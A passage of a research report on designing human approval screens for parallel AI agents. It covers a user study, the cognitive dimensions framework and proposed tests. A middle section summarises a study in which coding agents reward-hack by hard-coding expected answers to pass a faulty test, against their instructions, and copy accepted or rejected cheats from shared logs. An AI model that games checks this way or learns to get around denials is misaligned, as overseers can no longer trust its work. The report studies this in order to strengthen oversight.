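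Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tested ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary tools. Each project had six tickets (separate pieces of work).

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
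| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 per cent and the peak number of agents by about one. The self-ratings in the last two rows did not change significantly. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either. But people's awareness of when they were needed rose by more than two and a half points, so any gain in control was much smaller.

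Participants' comments help explain the gap. A developer can see from a blinking card that an agent is stuck, but has to read a busy agent's work to judge whether its approach is sensible. One participant felt "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the details. Two others said that checking each window by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agents were doing. ParallelPilot removed the need for those checks, so they lost some of their familiarity with the work. Blackwell and colleagues' candidate dimension "useful awkwardness" describes this loss well.

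The test measured speed better than quality. Long and colleagues checked that each finished ticket had led to real changes in the code, but participants did not have to review the code. When asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools. The short sessions also gave people little time to forget what an agent was doing, so recovering context is probably harder in practice than it was in the test. ParallelPilot also used an AI model to plan the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dashboard from the effect of a better plan.

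### When one agent's work affects another's

ParallelPilot's clearest success was on the dimension of hidden dependencies. People's ratings of how well they understood the links between tasks rose from 3.44 to 5.50 out of 7. These links matter for approvals because an action that suits one agent's task can damage another's. Suppose one agent is tidying a shared folder while a second is preparing a quarterly report from files in it. The first asks to delete an old spreadsheet that the second is about to read. The first agent's trace gives good reasons, and the reviewer approves. A reviewer who looks at either agent's screen alone can't see the conflict.

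A planning tool can find this link by comparing the files each agent uses. Agents also influence one another by example, but that link is harder to draw. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any workaround and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the test's expected answer.

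In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" if it didn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and made the decision instead. The figures below come from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
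|---|---|
| No teammates and no example | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by the AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record. They were far more likely to copy the same cheat when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", had no label, or had a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The audit note cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

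Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. The first is that agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, which they often cited in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents how to pass the faulty test, because every honest program had failed it and the cheat had passed. A "rejected" label removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the example.

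Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mainly if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

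The effect has limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The choice of model matters even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and no people took part.

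The finding about rejection is the most troubling one for a human reviewer. Clicking "Deny" stops one action by one agent, but if the refused command stays in a log that other agents read, they may learn from it how to get around the same obstacle. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the log would stop the copying. Removing it still seems a sensible precaution, provided the reviewer and any later auditor keep a full copy of the log.

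### The queue as a notation of its own

The framework can account for much of this. Blackwell and Green call for a separate analysis of each sub-device, and the list of waiting requests can count as one. Its marks are the requests, the agents' names and the waiting times, and its editing environment lets the reviewer sort, group, postpone and answer requests. Its medium also matters, because the reviewer can look back at a list that stays on the screen but not at a notification that vanishes after five seconds, which has the same fault as a spoken telephone menu. The reviewer's main activities are searching for the request that most needs an answer and exploratory understanding of how the requests are related.

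No published study appears to have analysed a queue of approvals this way, but several dimensions raise useful questions about it.

| Dimension | Question about the queue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the reviewer tell which agents are waiting? | A card that changes colour when an agent stops |
| Juxtaposability | Can they compare two requests side by side? | Two agents' changes to the same file |
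| Hidden dependencies | Can they see which other agents an answer affects? | A deletion in a folder another agent is using |
| Viscosity | Can they give several agents the same answer at once? | Five agents that need the same software package |
| Hard mental operations | How much do they have to remember when they switch? | A note of the agent's task and the last decision about it |
| Provisionality | Can they put a request aside without refusing it? | A "decide later" button |

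The robot experiments support this approach. When Olsen and Wood lowered the display's resolution so that people had to scroll, effort per robot rose by 25 to 46 per cent. ParallelPilot's gains in awareness came with better visibility and fewer hidden dependencies.

The framework can also help a designer foresee trade-offs. For example, sorting requests by urgency makes the most pressing one easy to find, but the rows move whenever a new request arrives, so a reviewer may click on the wrong one.

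The reply fails when the problem comes from the flow of requests. A queue has the same layout, links and operations with two agents as with eight, so an analyst would give it much the same profile. In the queueing example, however, the average wait is 19 seconds with two agents and more than five minutes with eight. An analyst can use the dimension of hard mental operations to describe the strain of a single switch between agents, but it doesn't include the number of switches per hour. A reviewer who is busy 97 per cent of the time may also have no time to consult a diagram of dependencies, however clear it is. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists attention allocation as the central problem of overseeing agents, whereas conventional systems were organised around commands, which the dimensions were designed for.

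The dimensions also can't tell an analyst how to prioritize tasks. An analyst can use them to check whether the queue displays each task's weight, but not to decide what the weight should be or whose delay matters most. The three-task example shows that even correct weights may not determine the order, because a new question from a third agent can change which of the first two the reviewer should answer.

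Behaviour that spreads between agents is the hardest case because the agents read the notation too. Blackwell and Green's dimensions describe what a notation does for its human users. A shared record in which every submission is easy to find, compare and understand would score well on those dimensions for the reviewer, but it would also show other agents clearly how to cheat. The reviewer could not tell from the record's structure how those agents would respond. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, nearly all those running one OpenAI model copied it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

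## How far can such a diagnosis be trusted?

Matching a dimension to a study whose result is already known is a weak test of the framework, because an analyst with more than a dozen dimensions to choose from can nearly always find one that fits. Better evidence would come from analysts independently reaching the same diagnosis and from predictions that could have failed but proved correct, but there is very little of either.

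Burnett, Dagit and colleagues used the dimensions in almost every project for ten years. They reported that their first attempt immediately revealed issues they had neglected in two of their own systems. This is good evidence that the vocabulary is useful to designers, though any careful second look might have revealed some of the same issues.

### Would two analysts agree?

Analysts might diagnose the same problem differently. The reviewer who wants to keep one of the 214 files can only allow or deny the whole request. One analyst might call this viscosity, because a small change takes a lot of work. Another might call it a lack of provisionality, because the reviewer can't mark one file as doubtful. A third might say the screen has no way to express "all but this one". Blackwell and Green call this last fault inexpressiveness and say the dimensions don't capture it easily. Their example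 is an electronic organiser that can't show that one appointment matters more than another.

All three analysts found the same fault, which may be enough for a design meeting. But if they counted the viscosity problems on two competing screens, they would get different totals from one another.

In *Modelling Unwarranted Commitment in Information Artefacts*, Roast (1999) complained that the "largely anecdotal nature" of the dimensions made them hard to apply consistently. In *An investigation into the validation of formalised cognitive dimensions*, Roast and Khazaei (2007) added that analysts emphasise different things and have trouble telling the dimensions apart, and that little research had examined how consistently people apply them. No published study appears to report how often analysts agreed when they assessed the same system separately.

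### Making the terms exact

Formal definitions could reduce the disagreement. Roast's definition of premature commitment uses a primary goal *p* and a secondary goal *q*. The commitment to *q* is "weakly premature" if:

- neither goal holds at the start;
- *p* can't come about until the user has entered or confirmed *q*;
- *p* implies *q*.

In the strong version, the last condition is instead that the two goals are independent of each other. Roast's example is a publishing program that asks how many pages a document will have before the user has written any. To classify this as weak or strong, the analyst still has to judge whether the page count is part of the finished document or a separate matter.

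By this report's own analysis, a bigger problem is that the definition counts every working approval gate as weakly premature, even if the reviewer has all the facts. Let *p* be "the agent has sent the file" and *q* be "the reviewer has approved sending it". Neither holds at the start, the agent can't send the file until the reviewer approves, and a sent file implies an approval, so the gate meets the definition. The definition covers the order of events but not what the user knows, and the user's knowledge is the only difference between approving a hotel deposit before the agent has looked up flights and approving it afterwards.

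Roast's definitions are more useful for predicting the effect of combining two interfaces. If users can switch freely between them, the combination's repetition viscosity is the lower of the two, but its knock-on viscosity is the sum of both. A button that moves 40 files at once can therefore save a reviewer 39 clicks, but it doesn't reduce the repairs needed after a mistaken approval.

Roast and Khazaei tested whether people recognise the formally defined properties. They used a program that checks every possible state of a small system for instances of three dimensions. They applied it to five versions of a toy whose buttons changed a cartoon face, for example by waking it up or giving it headphones. Each of 25 students tried two versions and judged whether 12 statements based on the program's results were true of each.

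| Dimension | Answers that agreed with the program | Answers that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary notation | 151 | 75 |
| Knock-on viscosity | 139 | 86 |
| Premature commitment | 46 | 40 |

For premature commitment, the result was no better than chance (*p* = 0.52). Only two of the 12 statements concerned it, and Roast and Khazaei suggest that students didn't have time to explore enough to check them. The toy also had no purpose, so students had little reason to feel that any choice came too early. Even the better results show only that people can often recognise a property once someone describes it to them, not that the property leads to mistakes.

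Another way to make the terms exact is to count. Blackwell and Green describe 18 benchmarks that Yang and colleagues devised for visual programming languages in 1997. One divides the number of dependencies a display shows by the number that exist. If other documents link to nine of the 214 files, a screen that shows only the deletion command scores 0 out of 9, and one that marks all nine files scores 9 out of 9. Analysts who agreed on what counts as a link would get the same scores. But a reviewer may never look at the marks, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee a better decision.

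### A prediction that failed

Kutar, Britton and Barker (2002), in *A Comparison of Empirical Study and Cognitive Dimensions Analysis*, checked a prediction against what readers did. They compared two diagrams that software designers use to show messages passing between the parts of a system. A sequence diagram arranges the messages from top to bottom in time order. A collaboration diagram arranges the parts by how they connect, and it numbers the messages.

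The three researchers each analysed both kinds of diagram separately, then agreed on a joint verdict. They expected people to read sequence diagrams more accurately, mainly because of differences in hidden dependencies, visibility, secondary notation and closeness of mapping. Then 124 first-year computing students answered five multiple-choice questions on each of six diagrams. The average scores for the two kinds were 3.16 and 3.18 out of 5, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.72). Scores varied far more with the subject of the diagram, from an average of 1.95 to 3.73.

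Kutar and colleagues offer two explanations. Familiarity with a subject, such as using a cash machine, may matter more than the structure of the diagram. Or the harder diagram may have made students work harder, which cancelled out its disadvantage. The second explanation could be used to excuse almost any failed prediction about accuracy. If it is right, students should have taken longer over the harder diagrams, but the study didn't report reading times.

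If reviewers make up for a poor structure with extra effort, the dimensions might predict errors better late in a session, when they are tired and have stopped making that effort. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by planting the same bad request early for some reviewers and late for others.

The dimensions did better in Green and Petre's timing of program edits, where edits took eight times as long in the most viscous language as in the least viscous. But a viscous notation is slow to edit by definition. Designers of approval screens most need to predict whether someone will misjudge a proposal, which is much harder.

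Green, Blandford and colleagues reviewed the framework in *Cognitive dimensions* (2006), 17 years after Green introduced it. They still asked whether anyone could show that the dimensions have real-world relevance, and whether the definitions needed separate repairs or a complete reorganisation. They also asked whether the original aims had been "too austere" in rejecting dimensions based on what users know. Kutar and colleagues' result suggests that the aims may have been too austere, if familiarity explains why the subject mattered so much.

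### Asking users to rate the dimensions

Researchers can also ask users about the dimensions directly. According to Blackwell and Green, the first questionnaire of this kind, from 1999, covered only the dimensions its authors considered relevant to the system. Blackwell and Green warned that people who select dimensions this way, especially designers evaluating their own work, may leave out the problems they have overlooked. Their own version, *A Cognitive Dimensions Questionnaire Optimised for Users* (2000), therefore covers every dimension in general terms, which makes it longer and possibly harder to understand. In *Cognitive Dimensions Profiles*, Britton and Kutar (2001) also found that analysing only some of the dimensions could miss important aspects of a notation.

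Few researchers have taken this advice. Hadhrawi and colleagues found 211 publications that used the framework for evaluation, only 25 of which used the questionnaire. They found another 585 that used the framework for discussion, and 208 of those concentrated on a single dimension.

In *SimStep*, Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for software they built to help teachers create science simulations from written descriptions. An AI model turns the description into a series of diagrams, which the teacher can correct before the model writes the code. Eleven teachers used the software and then rated it on eight dimensions from 1 to 6. The average was 4.61, with visibility highest at 5.14, and Kaputa and colleagues concluded that the tool "meets all the most relevant dimensions".

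A tool can be judged on a dimension only in relation to a particular activity. The teachers who rated the tool on eight dimensions also gave it an average of 4.66 on an ordinary usability questionnaire, so both sets of ratings may reflect how much they liked it. The eight dimensions didn't include hidden dependencies or error-proneness, although the tool's main purpose is to show users the model's unstated assumptions.

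Verma, Odak and Narechania (2026), in *SuperProvenanceWidgets*, describe a non-AI library that lets web developers record and display how people use sliders, menus and other controls. They assessed it themselves on three dimensions, without asking users, and found, for instance, that its low-level parts take more effort to work with than its ready-made ones. That is plausible, but it would be true of most software libraries.

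Neither study tests a prediction. To do that, the researchers would have had to name in advance a mistake that users would make with one design but not another, and then count how often users made it with each. Kaputa and colleagues gave the teachers only one interface, and Verma and colleagues had no users whose mistakes they could count.

### Can the group versions help?

Several researchers have extended the framework to notations that more than one person uses. Hadhrawi and colleagues list Hundhausen's communicative dimensions (2005) and a collaborative dimensions framework by Bresciani, Blackwell and Eppler (2008), which covers diagrams for shared knowledge work. *SigniFYI-CDN* (Ferreira, de Souza and colleagues, 2018) combines the dimensions with an analysis of communication, treating an interface as a message from its makers to its users. The inspector asks who is telling whom what,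 by what means and for what purpose. In one program they inspected, a button appeared to add a table to a report, but clicking it only produced an advertisement for the paid version.

These questions would be useful on an approval screen, where the text comes from several sources. The vendor wrote the buttons, the agent wrote the reasons for its request, and ordinary software may have counted the files.

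In other respects, a framework about collaboration is a poor fit for a reviewer and an agent. Colleagues who share a diagram can usually all see and change it. A reviewer often can't edit the agent's proposal, and the agent receives the reviewer's answer as text without seeing the screen. The agent also writes new text for every request, so an inspector can't examine all of its messages before release. The group versions seem better suited to several reviewers who share a queue and standing rules, for example when one hands over to another at the end of a shift. This assessment is original analysis, and no published study appears to have tried any of these versions on approval screens.

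### Auditing the folder screen

A diagnosis becomes testable when the analyst writes down what reviewers will get wrong. The following audit applies the five-step method to the folder example. It was made up for illustration, and nobody has tested it.

1. The system: The agent asks to run a command that deletes every file older than two years. The screen shows the command and the number 214, but no file names. The buttons are "Allow once", "Always allow in this folder" and "Deny".
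2. The activity: The reviewer checks the proposal against a settled instruction, which is to tidy the folder without removing anything that is in use. The audit assumes that the reviewer needs to see the files and what depends on them, to refuse part of a request easily, and to approve it without granting anything further.
3. The tasks: The reviewer has to notice a price list that is still in use, keep it while deleting the rest, and approve this batch only.
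4. The walkthrough: To find the price list, the reviewer has to leave the screen and search the folder. To discover that a quotation template uses it, they have to open the template. Keeping it means refusing all 214 deletions. Approving only this batch takes one click, but the button beside it grants a lasting permission of unclear scope.
5. The comparison: The screen falls short on visibility, hidden dependencies, viscosity and abstraction.

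A redesigned screen could list all 214 files, each with a box the reviewer can untick. The nine files that other documents link to would come first, each with the names of the documents that link to it. Files approved for deletion would stay in a bin for 30 days, and reviewers would have to write any standing rule on a separate page.

The redesign has its own drawbacks. The list is long, and the software can mark only the links it can detect, so a file that a colleague opens by hand every month would look unused.

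| Dimension | Screen feature | Predicted error | Measurement that would show the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Original: a command with no file names | Reviewers approve deleting a file whose name shows that it is current | They catch such a file just as often without the names |
| Hidden dependencies | Original: no links to other documents | Reviewers approve deleting a file that looks old but is in use | Marking the links saves no more of these files than a plain list of names does |
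| Viscosity | Original: no way to keep one file | Reviewers who notice the price list approve the whole batch anyway | Those who notice it save it just as often on both screens |
| Abstraction | Original: "Always allow in this folder" | Reviewers permit later actions they would have refused | When asked afterwards, they correctly describe what the rule allows |
| Diffuseness | Redesign: a list of 214 files | Reviewers miss unmarked files far down the list | They miss no more files at the bottom than at the top |

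Some of these predictions are too easy, since anyone could foresee without a theory that reviewers will miss a file name they can't see. The prediction about hidden dependencies is more demanding because testing it requires a third screen that lists the names without the links. Like Hossain and colleagues' linked screen, the redesign might work only because its layout is clearer. If so, it should help as much with files whose names already suggest a risk as with files that look harmless until the reviewer sees what uses them.

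The audit also misses the risk that reviewers will assume the 205 unmarked files are safe and stop checking them, just as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study seem to have made people more confident in wrong answers. No dimension predicts this, so a test should also record how confident reviewers are about each file they let through.

### What other frameworks would ask

Situation awareness, a concept from research on pilots and other operators, concerns what the reviewer knows. Mica Endsley's standard account has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A researcher could pause the session just before the reviewer answers, blank the screen and ask which files the agent will delete, which of them are in use, and what will happen to the quotation template afterwards. Unlike the audit, the answers would show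 whether a reviewer who approved a bad deletion had missed the price list or had noticed it and clicked "Allow" anyway.

Supervisory control, the tradition behind Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, treats the person as a manager of automated systems. Thomas Sheridan divided this work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. An analyst using this approach would look beyond the screen and ask whether the user could have protected the price list before the agent started, how many other agents are waiting, and whether anyone will tell the reviewer next week that the deletion was a mistake. The approach can also explain worse decisions during a busy hour.

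An analyst can apply the dimensions to a sketch, whereas testing what reviewers know takes a working prototype and participants, and studying their workload takes realistic sessions. A design team could therefore use the dimensions first, to decide which mistakes to look for, and then use the other methods to find out whether reviewers make them.

### How large would a decisive test be?

The existing comparison of linked and unlinked evidence was too small to settle the matter. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 32.5 per cent of unsafe requests with the log and 24.2 per cent with the linked screen. For a test with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size) at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of decisions needed on each screen is approximately

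*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. Putting in 0.325 and 0.242 gives 7.84 × 0.403 / 0.0069, or roughly 460 independent decisions on unsafe requests per screen. The study had 120. With that number, a real difference of this size would reach significance only about 30 per cent of the time, even if every decision were independent.

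The decisions weren't independent, because each person judged six unsafe requests and a careless reviewer is likely to be careless more than once. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. The table shows the effect of three assumed correlations.

| Correlation between one person's decisions | Unsafe decisions per screen | People per screen |
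|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 154 |

Hossain and colleagues tested each screen with 20 people, and half of the requests were unsafe, a much higher share than reviewers would normally see. A more realistic test would give each person a single unsafe request in a long session, which would take about 460 people per screen. That is expensive but possible. Anthropic's trial had 1,053 testers with one dangerous command each, which is enough people to compare two screens.

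Testing the framework's own explanation would take even more decisions. Suppose showing links lowers unsafe approvals by 8.3 percentage points for dangers that depend on a link and not at all for the rest. Detecting that difference would take about 960 independent decisions for each kind of request on each screen, or more than 3,800 in all. The test would also have to include harmless requests, to check that people weren't just refusing more requests of every kind.

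A large test could also count against the framework. If 460 independent decisions per screen showed no difference at all, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 6 points either way, which would rule out a benefit of 8.3 points. With 120 decisions per screen, the interval would extend about 12 points either way, so the same result would not rule out that benefit.
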